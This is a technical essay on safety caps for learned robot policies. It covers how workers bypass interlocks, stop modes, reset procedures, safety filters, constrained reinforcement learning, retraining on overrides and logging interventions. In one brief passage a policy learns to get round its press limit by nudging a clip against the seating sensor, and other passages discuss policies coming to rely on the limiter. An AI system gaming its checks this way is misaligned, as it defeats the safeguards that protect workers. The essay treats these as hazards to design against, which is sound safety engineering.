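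Under the rule, the clip cell's policy could still learn to align clips better or press more gently, and the regulation's wording would even allow it to lower its own cap. Neither the policy nor the shift supervisor could raise the cap from three to ten on the grounds that more attempts seat more clips. A developer who wanted more attempts for training data would need to show that these created no hazard, for example because the cell was locked and empty.

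The text is less clear about a policy that leaves the settings alone and learns to get around them. The arm could clear the count without changing any rule by nudging a loose clip against the seating sensor. The same section requires that errors in the control system's logic not lead to hazardous situations, which arguably covers this case. An engineer can avoid the legal question by choosing a sensor that the arm can't trip without seating the clip.

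### How often workers bypass interlocks, and why

People can also bypass a limiter. In DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, German workplace-safety specialists estimated that 27% of machines had a bypassed safeguard, including 10% where the bypass was permanent. In wood and metal companies, the total was about 40%. These estimates come from people who supervise the machines, not from inspections.

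An earlier German report by Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, gave a higher figure. DGUV reports it as at least 37% of stationary industrial machines, but KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) reports it as 37% of protective devices, so it's hard to tell how much bypassing has declined. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) attributes about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany to bypassing.

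Bypassing on this scale would disable limiters far more often than the failures calculated above. If a company permanently bypassed the limiter on one clip cell in ten, the average chance that a limiter was out of action would be at least 10%, more than 20 times the 0.44% from hidden hardware faults.

Workers mostly bypass safeguards to get a job done. In the DGUV survey, 63% of respondents named troubleshooting and clearing faults among the tasks where bypassing is most common, followed by setting up (52%) and repair (51%). These tasks often require someone to watch the machine move at close range, and many machines have no safe mode for that. Respondents reported the most bypassing for guards that open, such as interlocked doors. Of those surveyed, 45% said that workers bypassed these guards often or permanently, compared with 15% for devices such as light curtains, which get in the way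 less.

About half of the respondents had seen a case where a superior knew about a bypass, and a fifth had seen the manufacturer's own staff carry one out. Where managers tolerated bypassing, 37% of respondents reported that it had caused an accident, compared with 18% elsewhere.

The clip cell's limiter locks just when someone has to clear a fault, so if the cap trips on every slightly crooked clip, someone will soon bypass it with a jumper wire. Improving the policy until it rarely reaches the cap removes much of the temptation. The cell also needs a mode for clearing jams. Where a machine has to run with a protection disabled, the Machinery Regulation requires the mode selector to shut out all other control modes and to allow hazardous movements only under reduced risk, while someone holds down a control. In the clip cell, this mode would disconnect the policy and let the technician move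 the arm slowly and with little force, and the arm would stop when the technician let go of the control.

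## What the machine does when the limit is reached

When the clip cell's limiter blocks a fourth press, the arm has already drawn back from the clip, so the best response is to leave it there and call someone. The separate limit on how long a press may last is harder to handle. If it trips after 0.3 seconds, the arm may still be squeezing a hand, and freezing the arm would keep the hand squeezed.

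A machine that reaches a limit on an action can block only that action, hold its position, retreat, slow down, cut power to its motors, or call a person. Most machines combine several of these.

### Three standard ways to stop

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. *Safe drive controls with frequency inverters* (Werner, Zilligen and colleagues, 2019) matches each one to a function of modern motor drives. The table also includes a retreat, which is not one of the standard categories.

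| Response | What the motor does | A clamped hand | A raised load | A two-legged humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category 0: safe torque off (STO) | Loses power at once and coasts | Stays trapped if a brake locks the arm | Drops unless a brake holds it | Falls |
| Category 1: safe stop 1 (SS1) | Slows under control, then loses power | Stays trapped if a brake locks the arm | Stops smoothly, then depends on the brake | Falls when the power goes, unless it has already reached a stable posture |
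| Category 2: safe stop 2 (SS2) | Slows under control, then holds its position under power | Stays trapped, and the motor resists attempts to push the arm away | Stays up while the power and the drive work | Stays up only if its joints may keep moving |
| Retreat | Backs away, then waits | Comes free if the way back is clear | Depends on the path | May need several more steps |

SS1 relies on the drive to slow the motor. The simplest version waits a set time and then cuts the power, but a faulty drive could speed the motor up in the meantime. Werner and colleagues give the example of a sugar centrifuge, whose drum weighs tonnes and can break loose if it becomes unbalanced. They consider it essential to monitor the motor as it slows in such a machine, so that the drive cuts the power as soon as something goes wrong.

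### Freeing a hand and holding up a load

None of the three standard stops moves the arm off a trapped hand. DGUV's guide to collaborative robots therefore requires that a trapped person always have a way to get free, such as a switch that releases the brakes. But a vertical axis slides down when its brake opens, so rescuers have to prop it up first, according to *Freeing a person caught by the robot*, a section of a Yamaha manual. *Emergency safety information*, from an ABB manual, warns that the arm's weight can increase the pressure on the trapped person when the brakes are released, and that moving a larger robot may require a crane.

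A machine that backs away by itself is quicker. DGUV's *IFA Report 2/2017e* (2017) works through the design of a guillotine for cutting stacks of paper. If someone reaches through the light curtain, the machine interrupts the cut, and springs return the knife and clamping bar to their starting positions, freeing anyone caught underneath.

Robot arms offer something similar, but not for every fault. Doosan Robotics' *Robot limits and safety* describes a response in which the arm gives way in the direction opposite to a collision and then waits. Engineers can select this response for collisions and for violations of the tool-force limit. The only option for a joint-torque violation is STO, and the only options for the emergency stop are STO and SS1. If a worker presses the emergency stop while the arm is on a colleague's hand, the arm might therefore lock in place and trap the hand. An old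 edition of the emergency-stop standard, from ISO (1996), required that an emergency stop not disable any means of releasing trapped people.

In the clip cell, a press that lasts too long should trigger a short retreat along the path the arm came in on, followed by a power cut. The safety controller, rather than the policy, should command this movement, because the policy's commands put the arm on the hand.

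Raised loads need the opposite treatment, since any movement after the power goes off is likely to be downwards. DGUV's *Gravity-loaded axes* (2021) says that wear or oil can weaken a brake until the load sinks or falls. Where workers reach under a load, DGUV calls for the machine to test its brake automatically at least once every eight hours or every shift. Where people have to stand underneath, it calls for a second device to catch the load. Passing the test shows that the brake can hold a stationary load, but not that it can stop a moving one in the usual distance.

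DGUV also prefers a category 1 stop because it spares the brakes. This matters for a limiter that trips often, because braking hard on every trip gradually wears out the brake that holds the load up.

### Humanoids and the standard they are waiting for

A two-legged humanoid cannot safely switch off until it sits, crouches or lies down. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) gives the average current model as 163 centimetres tall and 66 kilograms. If its centre of mass is halfway up, a fall to the floor releases about 530 joules, over 5,000 times the energy that a hard clip press puts into a hand. Not all of that energy would reach a person underneath, but a small part would be enough to injure them.

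SS2 keeps the power on after the motor stops, but the drive checks that the motor stays within a set distance of its position and cuts the power if it strays. A humanoid balances by moving its joints, so a tight check on its legs could cut the power and cause the fall that SS2 was supposed to prevent.

Most safety standards require that a stop not create new hazards. Prather and Keller point out that a moving humanoid may have to take further steps or throw out an arm to reach a stable state, and could hit someone in doing so. They also doubt that the usual failure rates per hour describe the risk well. A robot can lose its balance on a wet floor even when every component is working. Nobody has published a standard test of how well a humanoid recovers its balance.

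Mint reports that Neura Robotics designed its 80-kilogram humanoid to try to regain its balance after a fault and, if it can't, to collapse onto itself like a demolished building. Dexmate uses a wheeled base instead of legs and puts the battery and electronics in it to keep the center of gravity low. For a job on a flat factory floor, I doubt legs add enough to justify the risk of a fall.

ISO is drafting a safety standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright. A committee was reviewing a draft in June 2026. ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026) reports that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part and aim to publish the standard around May 2028, three years after the project was approved. Carole Franklin of the US trade association A3, who gave that date, called the schedule fast for a standard.

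The new standard will cover only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it would not apply to the dancing robot in the Cupertino restaurant. It also leaves out robots that a person steers entirely by remote control. A second part, on complete installations, will come later. Restaurants and homes come under the service-robot standard, ISO 13482, whose revision had reached its final draft by June 2026. Prather and Keller note that the existing text includes an instruction for designers to minimise falls but nothing on robots that balance themselves.

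China's first six national standards for humanoids take effect sooner, on 1 April 2027, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). They recommend a top walking speed of 0.5 metres per second near people, at which the average humanoid has about 8 joules of kinetic energy. Walking slowly gives good protection in a collision, but does little to reduce the 530 joules of energy in a fall.

### Caps that stop a needed action

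The main objection to a cap is that the blocked action may be the one that would have saved someone. The clearest case is an implanted defibrillator, which shocks the heart when it detects a rhythm that would soon kill the patient. It gives at most about five to eight shocks per episode, depending on the model, and restarts the count once it detects a normal rhythm.

In the MADIT II trial, roughly one in nine patients with a defibrillator received at least one mistaken shock, triggered by a rhythm that didn't need it or by electrical noise. A broken lead can produce noise that looks like a lethal rhythm, and the device may then shock a conscious patient repeatedly.

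A later trial of 1,500 patients, MADIT-RIT (2012), tested settings under which the device treated only rhythms of 200 beats a minute or more. Compared with conventional settings, these cut the risk of a first inappropriate treatment (rapid pacing or a shock) by 79% and the risk of death by 55%. The trial is good evidence against needless treatment, but it doesn't support any particular cap on shocks because it didn't vary how many the device could give.

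There is less evidence on the opposite failure, and it consists mostly of reports on single patients whose device reached its cap on shocks during a dangerous rhythm. These cases show that reaching the cap is an emergency in which the patient needs outside help within minutes, though they can't show whether another shock would have worked.

A cap is still reasonable because each failure makes it less likely that another attempt is a good idea. Suppose that in the clip cell, one unseated clip in 1,000 has a hand behind it, and that a press seats a crooked clip 90% of the time but never seats a clip with a hand in the way. The probability of a hand is 0.1% before the first press and rises to 1% after one failed press, 9% after two and 50% after three. These figures somewhat overstate the danger, because a badly bent clip also fails every time, but the probability of a hand still rises with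 each failure.

Failed shocks are also evidence that the device has misread the heart or that shocks don't work on this patient. The defibrillator's cap should still be higher than the clip cell's, because a missed shock can kill the patient, while a missed clip loses only a few minutes of production.

### Rate limits and the Gripen accidents

Slowing a machine down can be dangerous if the machine has to balance itself, because its movements then lag behind its commands. Suppose a pilot commands a control surface to swing 10° either way, following 10 sin(5*t*), where *t* is in seconds. At its fastest, this command changes by 10 × 5 = 50° per second. An actuator limited to 25° per second can't keep up, so its position follows a zigzag that lags behind the command.

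Each swing from the centre to the peak lasts a quarter of a cycle, or 0.314 seconds, so the surface gets only 25 × 0.314 = 7.9° from the centre. It turns round when the falling command meets it, which gives a lag *φ* of

cos *φ* = 7.85/10, so *φ* ≈ 38°

or 0.13 seconds. If the pilot reacts to the weak response by commanding 20° swings, the surface still moves only 7.9°, but the lag grows to 67°, or 0.23 seconds. The corrections now arrive when the aircraft has already begun to swing back, and push it further the wrong way. The pilot corrects harder, which adds more delay.

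Sweden's Gripen fighter, which is unstable without its flight computer, crashed twice in accidents of this kind. The first was a prototype landing at Linköping in February 1989, and the second was flying in a display over Stockholm in August 1993. Test pilot Lars Rådeström was flying both times and survived. Large, rapid stick movements had driven the control surfaces to their maximum speed, and the resulting lag behind his commands helped turn his corrections into oscillations. Saab later changed the software so that a surface at its speed limit reverses as soon as the command does, without first catching up.

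A safety rate limit would cause the same lag as the actuator's own rate limit. The lag does no harm in the clip cell, because each press ends before the next begins and nothing depends on the presses for balance. If a humanoid did the same job, the limit should apply to the pressing movement of its hands but not to its ankles, which must move freely to keep it upright.

### Choosing between a stop and a reduced mode

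Engineers can choose between stopping the machine and running it in a reduced mode by working out what would happen if it did nothing until a person arrived. If nobody would get hurt, it should stop. Otherwise, it should block the capped action, keep only the functions that prevent harm, and move to a state in which it can stop. The reduced mode needs its own limits on force and time, because without them the machine could carry on as before.

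By this rule, the clip cell's arm should retreat and switch off. A humanoid should take its hands off the work, crouch, and only then cut its power. The modified 737 MAX can disable MCAS and keep flying because the pilots don't need MCAS to land. A defibrillator that has used up its shocks should keep monitoring the heart so that it can treat a new episode, and sound an alarm so that someone knows to call an ambulance.

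The right response can also change halfway through an action. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that stopping a robot midway can create risks, and that companies should approve in advance how it may end each action. He suggests testing this by withdrawing permission at random moments and comparing what the robot does with the approved plan. For the clip cell, that means tripping the limiter as the arm approaches, as it presses and as it draws back, with a force gauge in place of the hand.

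### Who may reset the limiter, and from where

Once the machine has stopped, how it is reset determines whether it stays stopped long enough to help. Werner and colleagues explain that resetting an emergency stop must not restart the machine, and that people may reset it only where someone triggered it. That lets them look at the danger zone before they clear the command. ISO (2006) made manual reset an explicit requirement for emergency stops.

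ISO 13849-1 has similar rules for resetting protective stops, such as one triggered by a light curtain, according to a summary by PLCnext, an industrial control platform. All the protective equipment must be working, the reset must come from a separate hand-operated device from which the operator can see the whole zone, and the reset must not set anything moving. The reset takes effect when the operator releases the button, so a button that someone has taped down can't keep clearing the stop.

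Where a person could be hidden from view, one reset device isn't enough. Fortress Safety's *What is the correct way to restart machinery safely* describes a procedure with two. Someone checks the danger zone, presses the first device inside it, then leaves and presses the second outside within a limited time. With a maintenance team, one member may also reset the machine while another is still inside. IDEC, which makes emergency-stop switches, recommends a version that needs a key.

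The person clearing the fault also has to deal with its cause. Hyundai Robotics' *Recovery in case of robot force violations* tells the operator what to do after an outside force trips a robot's force limit: remove whatever is pushing on the robot, check that the monitoring screen shows "SAFE", and only then clear the fault. The screen can confirm that the force has gone, but a person's hand may still be close to the robot.

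An easy reset undoes most of this. Suppose the clip cell's limiter has a reset button within reach, and the operator presses it by habit five seconds after each alarm, much as Therac-25 operators pressed P. The arm then presses three times every 12 seconds, so the hand receives 15 presses a minute, half as many as with no limiter. Some robots can reset without the operator. Doosan's settings include a protective stop that resets itself and resumes, which is convenient when a worker steps briefly through a light curtain but would be a mistake for a repetition limit.

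In the clip cell, a trained operator should be able to reset the limiter from a spot with a clear view of the clip, after checking behind the panel by eye. Someone at a remote desk should not be able to reset it, because they would rely on the same kind of camera that didn't show the hand to the policy. If the limiter locks again on the same clip, the next reset should require a technician's key, because six presses have failed by then and the same operator is unlikely to find what they missed the first time.

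## Learned policies that work under a limit

Every lockout in the clip cell requires a visit from an operator or a technician. A company will accept that for a trapped hand, but probably not for every crooked clip. The engineer therefore wants a policy that usually seats the clip within three presses and stops requesting presses after the third. The limiter still enforces the cap, but it needs to do so less often when the policy is well trained.

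### Adding the count to the policy's inputs

A cap on presses creates the same problem as the apple-weighing task described earlier. The arm should press an unseated clip at first, but after three presses it should draw back and wait. The image can be identical in both cases.

The remedy is to augment the state with *c*, the number of presses used on the current clip. If *s* is what the sensors measure, the policy becomes π(*a* | *s*, *c*), the probability of action *a* given both. The count goes up by one with each press and returns to zero when the sensor confirms that the clip is seated. The pair (*s*, *c*) then contains everything about the past that the cap depends on.

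The limiter should supply the count *c* to the policy over a read-only connection. If the policy kept its own count in a learned memory, that count would sometimes differ from the limiter's, since even the better memories described earlier made many counting errors.

The count is also useful before the arm reaches the cap. Suppose the arm can press a crooked clip quickly, which takes 2 seconds and works 70% of the time, or realign it first, which takes 7 seconds and works 95% of the time. A lockout adds 120 seconds. An engineer can find the best plan by working backwards from the last press. With one press left, pressing quickly takes an average of 2 + 0.3 × 120 = 38 seconds and realigning first takes 7 + 0.05 × 120 = 13, so the arm should realign the clip. With two left, pressing quickly averages 2 + 0.3 × 13 = 5.9 seconds and realigning first about 7.7, so the arm should press quickly.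 It should also press quickly with three left.

| Policy | Average time per crooked clip | Clips that end in a lockout |
|---|---|---|
| Always quick | 6.0 s | 2.7% |
| Always careful | 7.4 s | 0.01% |
| Best random mix without the count | 5.8 s | 1.6% |
| Quick, quick, careful | 3.8 s | 0.45% |

Only a policy that receives the count can follow the last plan. Without the count, a policy does best by randomly choosing a quick press about 80% of the time, which takes 50% longer than the plan and causes more than three times as many lockouts.

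The policy needs different inputs under other limits. Under a token bucket, it needs the number of tokens and the time until the next one. Under a sliding window, it needs the times of the recent presses, and under a decaying sum, the current total.

Under a daily limit, a learned controller needs the number of actions already taken and the time of day as inputs. Voltage control on a power grid is probably the closest existing task, because utilities limit how often they switch capacitor banks and transformer taps to reduce wear on the contacts. With one switching operation left for the day, a small voltage error may not be worth correcting at eight in the morning, but could well be worth it at eleven at night. A controller that receives only the voltage can't distinguish these two cases.

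A policy that plans several movements at once might include two presses in one sequence, and the count would be out of date by the second press. The simplest solution is to end each sequence after one press.

### Limits that hold only on average

In reinforcement learning, a policy tries actions and training makes the ones that earn more reward more likely. The simplest way to discourage excess presses is to subtract something from the reward for each. Constrained reinforcement learning instead keeps the reward and the harm separate. It looks for the policy that maximises

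E[Σ *rₜ*] subject to E[Σ *kₜ*] ≤ *d*

where *rₜ* is the reward at step *t*, *kₜ* is a cost (here 1 for every press after the third), *d* is the budget, and E is the average over many runs. A common method, called Lagrangian, maximises E[Σ *rₜ*] − *λ*(E[Σ *kₜ*] − *d*) and raises the penalty *λ* for as long as the average cost is over budget.

A limit on the expectation E constrains only the average across runs, so a few runs can go far over it. Suppose the budget is a mean of 2 excess presses per run. A policy meets it if 95 runs out of 100 have no excess presses and the other 5 have 40 each, because 5 × 40/100 = 2. Those 5 runs could be the ones in which a hand is behind the clip.

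Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) likewise object in *Turning Safety into Competence* that a budget above zero can permit rare catastrophes. They add that the average cost depends on the situations in training, so a policy may stay within its budget in training and exceed it elsewhere. If the clip cell's training never included a hand, its average cost does not measure how safe the cell is around hands.

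Setting *d* to zero would in principle forbid every excess press, because a cost that is never negative can average zero only if it is always zero. But training estimates the average from a limited number of runs, and 1,000 runs without an excess press are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as about 3 in 1,000.

Wu and colleagues tested two constrained methods on four-legged robots playing a touchdown game, in which a robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. In simulated matches, policies trained with these methods avoided all three in 65% and 69% of games. When a real robot using one of these policies played against a human, it broke a rule in all ten attacking trials. In ten defending trials it broke none, but it never stopped the human because it crossed the field without challenging them.

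Penalties appear more effective in the force-limiting work by Mulkana and colleagues. Their policy earned reward for touching a hand with less than 50 newtons and lost reward in proportion to any force above that. When they trained it in simulation only to reach the hand, 52% of runs exceeded 50 newtons. Adding the force term cut this to 13%, and adding terms for smooth movement and a gentle approach cut it to 0.2%. A Lagrangian method had the same violation rate but completed the task in 56% of runs, compared with 87% for their policy. A penalty of this kind limits force only on average, and the simulated policy could still exceed the safe energy when its actions included random noise, so they added a check on every action before testing it on people.

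### Checking every action

A safety filter, sometimes called a shield, applies its rule to every command rather than to an average. Mulkana and colleagues assumed a mass of 0.93 kilograms for the arm's moving end, so their 0.30-joule energy limit permits a top speed of √(2 × 0.30/0.93), or about 0.8 metres per second. If the policy commands a higher speed, the filter scales it down without changing the direction.

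In 30 separate tests on the real robot, only half of the reaches ended within a centimetre of the target. Mulkana and colleagues attribute this partly to differences between simulation and reality and partly to the filter, which suppresses small corrections near the target. Some of the people in the handover trials moved their hands to help the robot finish, so the low forces in those trials are good evidence that contact was gentle but weaker evidence that the robot could do the job unaided.

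Many filters use a control barrier function, *h*, which measures how far the machine is from breaking a rule. For collisions, *h* might be the distance to an obstacle. In a version that works step by step, the filter requires

*h*(next) ≥ (1 − *α*) *h*(now)

where *α* is between 0 and 1. With *α* = 0.5, the arm may use up at most half of its remaining distance in each step, so it slows down as it gets closer and never touches the obstacle. When a command would break this condition, the filter picks the nearest command that satisfies it.

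The same scheme can enforce a budget of presses. If *b* = 3 − *c* is the number of presses left, the constraint is *b* ≥ 0 at every step of every run. The filter then allows a press only if at least one is left, just as the latched counter does. In the example with 100 runs, no run could exceed the budget.

Engineers who apply a barrier designed for distances to a count of presses have to set *α* to 1. With *α* = 0.5, the arm could go from three presses left to two and from two to one, but going from one to zero would break the condition, so the intended cap of three would become a cap of two.

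A machine may also need to keep part of its budget in reserve so that it can stop safely. The clip cell can stop pressing at any time, so it can safely use its last press. A walking robot that needs two hard steps to reach a stable crouch must keep two in reserve, so its filter should require *b* ≥ 2 until the robot starts to crouch.

### When a filter leads the policy into unfamiliar situations

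After a filter blocks a harmful action, the policy has to continue from the state the filter leaves the machine in. If the policy never encountered that situation in training, its next actions may be poor. Researchers call this distribution shift.

Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, tested a diffusion policy, which builds its movements from random noise, with and without a safety filter. The policy controlled a real arm that put red blocks in a box while a person picked up green ones from the same table. With no filter, it finished the task in 77% of 30 runs but broke the safety rule in every run. A barrier function that steered the arm away from the person prevented this, but success fell to 43% because the arm often ended up in positions that the training examples didn't cover.

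Their own filter keeps the arm on its planned path and changes only its speed. It calculates everywhere the person could be by the time the arm can stop, and brakes if the arm could hit them before stopping. This gave 80% success with no violations. They also left speed out of the policy's inputs, so the policy received the same inputs whether the arm was slowed or at full speed.

Staying on the path wouldn't solve the clip cell's problem, because a trapped hand stays where it is, while the person in the sorting task moves away and the arm continues. If the limiter stopped the arm just short of a fourth press, a policy that doesn't receive the press count would get a familiar image and command the same press again. A slowdown can safely be hidden from the policy because it doesn't change the right movement, but a used-up budget does, so the policy has to receive it as an input.

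A policy can instead be trained for the places where a filter might leave it. In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) had a robot arm put a sponge in a basket and close a drawer, with an obstacle on the direct route. They tested two vision-language-action models 20 times on each task. After training on ordinary demonstrations, both models hit the obstacle every time without a filter. A filter prevented all collisions, but the models completed the tasks in only 5% to 40% of runs.

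The researchers next replaced 150 of the 200 training demonstrations with more varied ones. In one version of the new set, a person completed the task along curved or offset routes with nothing in the way. In the other, the person steered around an obstacle in several ways. With the filter on, the success rate rose to 65–75% with the first version and 75–90% with the second. The number of demonstrations stayed the same, so the improvement came from their variety.

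The filter was still necessary after training. When Huang and colleagues switched it off for one of the models on the sponge task, the share of runs without a collision fell from 100% to 80% with the varied routes and 65% with the obstacle demonstrations. With unfamiliar obstacles, it fell to 50% and 35%, respectively.

Demonstrations for the clip cell should include some that start after the third failed press, with the clip still unseated and *c* = 3. In these, a person would show the arm drawing back and waiting. Ordinary demonstrations seldom include this, because the people who record them usually seat the clip.

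What the filter does after refusing a command matters as well. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling*, simulated an arm carrying groceries past a battery, where a metal object close to both terminals could cause a short circuit. They kept the policy and the filter's rule the same and changed only the response to a refusal, with 192 matched runs for each:

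| Response to a refused command | Task success | Runs with a hazard | Steps refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 45% | 27% | none |
| Hold still | 15% | 4% | 20.6% |
| Move away from the terminals | 43% | 2% | 2.0% |
| Smallest change that satisfies the rule | 47% | 14% | 1.7% |

The filter blocked ten times as many commands when the arm held still as when the arm moved away, probably because the image barely changed and the policy kept outputting nearly the same movement. Making the smallest change preserved task success but left the object near the terminals, where the hazard persisted. In a second task with another policy, holding still reduced success much less, so the size of the effect depends on the task. The filter had exact positions from the simulator, which a filter on a real machine would have to estimate.

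This supports the earlier choice to have the clip cell's arm retreat rather than freeze.

A filter can also be trained to fit a finished policy. In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026) used a robot hand that turns objects to requested positions. They left its policy unchanged and trained a second program to add small corrections meant to keep the hand from dropping the object. On the real hand, drops fell from 16 to 4, while the share of positions reached fell from 95.2% to 91.5%. Engineers can adjust the strength of the corrections to favor either fewer drops or more positions reached. Because such a filter doesn't guarantee safety and four drops remained, it would be better used alongside a press counter than in place of one.

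### When the policy relies on the limiter

Another way to avoid unfamiliar situations is to keep the filter on during training, so that the policy learns what happens after the filter blocks a command. Wu and colleagues did this for their touchdown robots. They first trained a filter against a simulated adversary that tried to make the robot fail, then trained the playing policy with the filter changing its commands.

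In simulation against the other methods, the policy trained with the filter won 76.5% of games between evenly matched robots and avoided a fall, exit or collision in 90%. Adding the same filter to the other policies only after training raised their safety rates by up to 22 percentage points and changed their win rates by at most 7 points. In a second game with an attacker and a defender, adding the filter after training hurt performance more, and one policy's win rate fell from 68% to 46%. On the real robot, the policy trained with the filter reached its goal in 7 of 10 attacks against a human and held the human off in 7 of 10 defences.

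These results are good evidence for training with the limiter in place, but they do not show whether the policy came to rely on it. Wu and colleagues think the policy learned to avoid needless refusals. They also observed that it learned clever tactics early because the filter caught its mistakes, so it did not have to learn about them through falls. They did not test the policy with the filter off, so nobody knows which mistakes it would still have made.

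The policy is likely to rely on the limiter because a blocked press earns the same reward as a wait. In the clip cell, suppose that *c* = 3. The arm waits whether the policy requests a wait or requests a press that the limiter blocks, so training does not favour requesting a wait. The policy can go on requesting 30 presses a minute for as long as the lock lasts, and each request is another demand on the limiter. If the limiter then fails, or a technician bypasses it, the arm presses.

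The nearest measurement comes from *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), in which Cao, Zhao and colleagues trained a policy to balance a pole on a simulated cart behind a Simplex monitor of the kind described earlier. The simple controller always steered the cart to the centre, while the policy's task was to reach a point 10 or 20 centimetres from it. The simple controller's takeovers became less frequent at first but stopped declining after about 20,000 training steps.

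Cao and colleagues explain that, during a takeover, the executed action doesn't depend on what the policy proposed, so the policy gets little information about how to avoid the next one. Their alternative blends the two controllers:

executed action = (1 − *λ*) × policy's action + *λ* × safe action

The weight *λ* is near 0 well inside the safe region and rises to 1 at its edge, so the policy's proposals affect the outcome right up to the edge, and the policy depended less and less on the safe controller as training went on. In four simulated tasks, the blended version had no safety violations, and on the hardest ones it also earned more reward than the policy with hard takeovers.

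Blending suits quantities that can vary smoothly, such as force or speed. It doesn't work for a count of presses, because the arm either makes a fourth press or doesn't. An engineer could lower the permitted force with each attempt, but a stuck clip may need more force, and the final cutoff would still be abrupt.

A small penalty for each refused request is a simpler fix for the clip cell. At *c* = 3, requesting a press and requesting a wait otherwise have the same result, so any penalty above zero makes waiting the better choice. This works only if the policy receives the count. Without it, the policy can't predict which requests the limiter will refuse, and a large penalty could train it never to press.

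The engineer should also measure how much the policy still relies on the limiter. One test is to disconnect the limiter in simulation, keep the count shown to the policy at 3, and record how many more presses the policy makes. Letting the count rise to 4 would make the result hard to interpret, because a policy trained behind the limiter has never received a 4. On the real machine, the number of refused requests per lockout gives a rougher measure without removing any protection.

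### What the robot experiments limited

The experiments use very different machines and methods, but all of them limit the size of an action or the states the machine may enter.

| Experiment | Machine | What the limit applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Mulkana and colleagues | Arm taking objects from a hand | Contact force and kinetic energy |
| Römer and colleagues | Arm working beside a person | Position, or energy on contact |
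| Huang and colleagues | Arm with an obstacle in its way | Position |
| Wu and colleagues | Four-legged robot in a game | Falls, field boundary and collisions |
| Cao and colleagues | Cart and pole, drone and others | States the machine may enter |
| Cao and colleagues | Simulated arm near a battery | Position |
| Chuang and colleagues | Robot hand | Dropping the object |

None of them capped the number of forceful actions.

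The findings about filters probably carry over in part. Refusing a fourth press should put the policy in unfamiliar situations and lead it to rely on the limit, for the same reasons that refusing a movement does. But a position limit usually leaves another route to the goal, as in the sponge task, whereas a used-up budget can leave none. The policy then has to learn to give up, which the success rates in these experiments don't measure. A direct test would compare policies with and without the press count under the same cap, include clips that can never seat, and report the refused requests and the clips the arm abandoned too early.

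### Retraining on overrides

Once the cell is running, people will sometimes stop the arm and finish the job by hand or with a remote control. Each intervention is an example of what the policy should have done, which engineers can add to the training data.

Such examples are valuable because they come from situations that the policy itself got into, while ordinary demonstrations cover only those a skilled person encounters. Suppose a policy makes a mistake with probability 0.001 at each step and can't recover from it. In a run of 200 steps, it will spend an average of about 19 in the wrong place. If corrections teach it to recover within 10 steps, the average falls to about 2, even though it makes new mistakes at the same rate.

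The standard procedure is DAgger (dataset aggregation). The policy runs, a teacher supplies the right action for each situation that comes up, and the engineers add these examples to the training data and retrain the policy. In the human version, a person watches and takes over when necessary, so the new examples cluster around failures.

Retraining on overrides has the same problem as the original training if the data omit the count of attempts. For example, 1,000 stored images might show an unseated clip. In 900 of them the arm went on to press and seat the clip, and in 100 a worker stopped the arm after too many attempts. If the images look alike, the policy learns to press 90% of the time. It will then press a trapped hand nine times on average before it first stops, and may start again afterwards. Storing the count with each image removes the conflict between the examples, because the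 presses come at low counts and the stops at high ones.

In general, teachers can't make up for an input the policy lacks. Chuang and colleagues used DAgger in simulation, with trained policies rather than people as the teachers. On the real hand, the policy using a wrist camera reached 72% of its goals, while the one using exact positions from a motion-capture system reached 95.2%. The motion-capture policy also had extra training, but the camera policy's poorer information probably explains much of the difference.

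Results from Huang and colleagues suggest how many corrections a company might need. Their obstacle demonstrations resemble overrides, since a person shows how to finish the task after leaving the usual route. With 50 of the varied demonstrations instead of 150, the policy completed the sponge task safely in 50% to 60% of runs, compared with 5% for ordinary demonstrations. But the researchers chose and recorded these demonstrations in advance. In a factory, the mix of overrides depends on which faults occur, and some overrides are mislabeled, so 50 of them may teach the policy less.

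The limiter's refusals are another source of training examples, and they are easier to collect. Each one is a record of a request that the policy shouldn't have made and the count at the time. The engineer can use these examples to teach the policy when to stop, but needs recordings of people clearing the jam to teach it how to seat the clip sooner.

Retraining on refusals alone might also teach the policy to stop after one press, which would end the lockouts but leave many good clips unseated. Engineers should therefore keep successful second and third presses in the training data, and compare the numbers of seated clips and refusals before and after retraining.

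Even a small change in retraining produces a new policy, which may request presses more often than the old one or in different places. The engineer should therefore repeat the tests for reliance before the new policy runs near people. The cap stays at three regardless of what the new policy has learned.

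## What an override record contains and how it is protected

A log that records only the word "intervention" and a time doesn't give engineers enough information to retrain a policy on its overrides or find out why someone got hurt. In the clip cell, "intervention" could mean that a worker took the controls, the limiter blocked a fourth press, a technician bypassed the limiter, or someone steered the arm remotely.

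### Four events behind one word

| Event | What commands the arm afterwards | Does the limiter still work? | What the record needs most |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker takes over at the cell | The worker | Yes | Who took over, and with which control |
| The limiter blocks the policy | The policy, except for presses on that clip | Yes | The count and the cap |
| Someone bypasses the limiter | The policy | No | Who allowed it, and when it began and ended |
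| A remote operator steps in | The remote operator | Yes | The login, the network delay and the images the operator received |

Merging these events can make a dangerous change look like progress. Suppose the cell logs 60 interventions one month, all of them refusals by the limiter, and 30 the next. The policy may have improved, or a technician may have bypassed the limiter halfway through the second month, which would halve the total by ending the refusals that day.

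A bypass is the hardest of the four to record because a jumper wire sends no message, so the recorder has to infer it. If the switch on the arm registers a fourth press on an unseated clip and the limiter has reported no refusal, the limiter isn't working. To detect this, the recorder needs its own connection to the switch.

One jam can produce several of these events. For example, the limiter might lock, a technician might bypass it to free the clip, and a remote operator might then move the arm. Each event needs its own record, with a shared incident number so that an investigator can link them.

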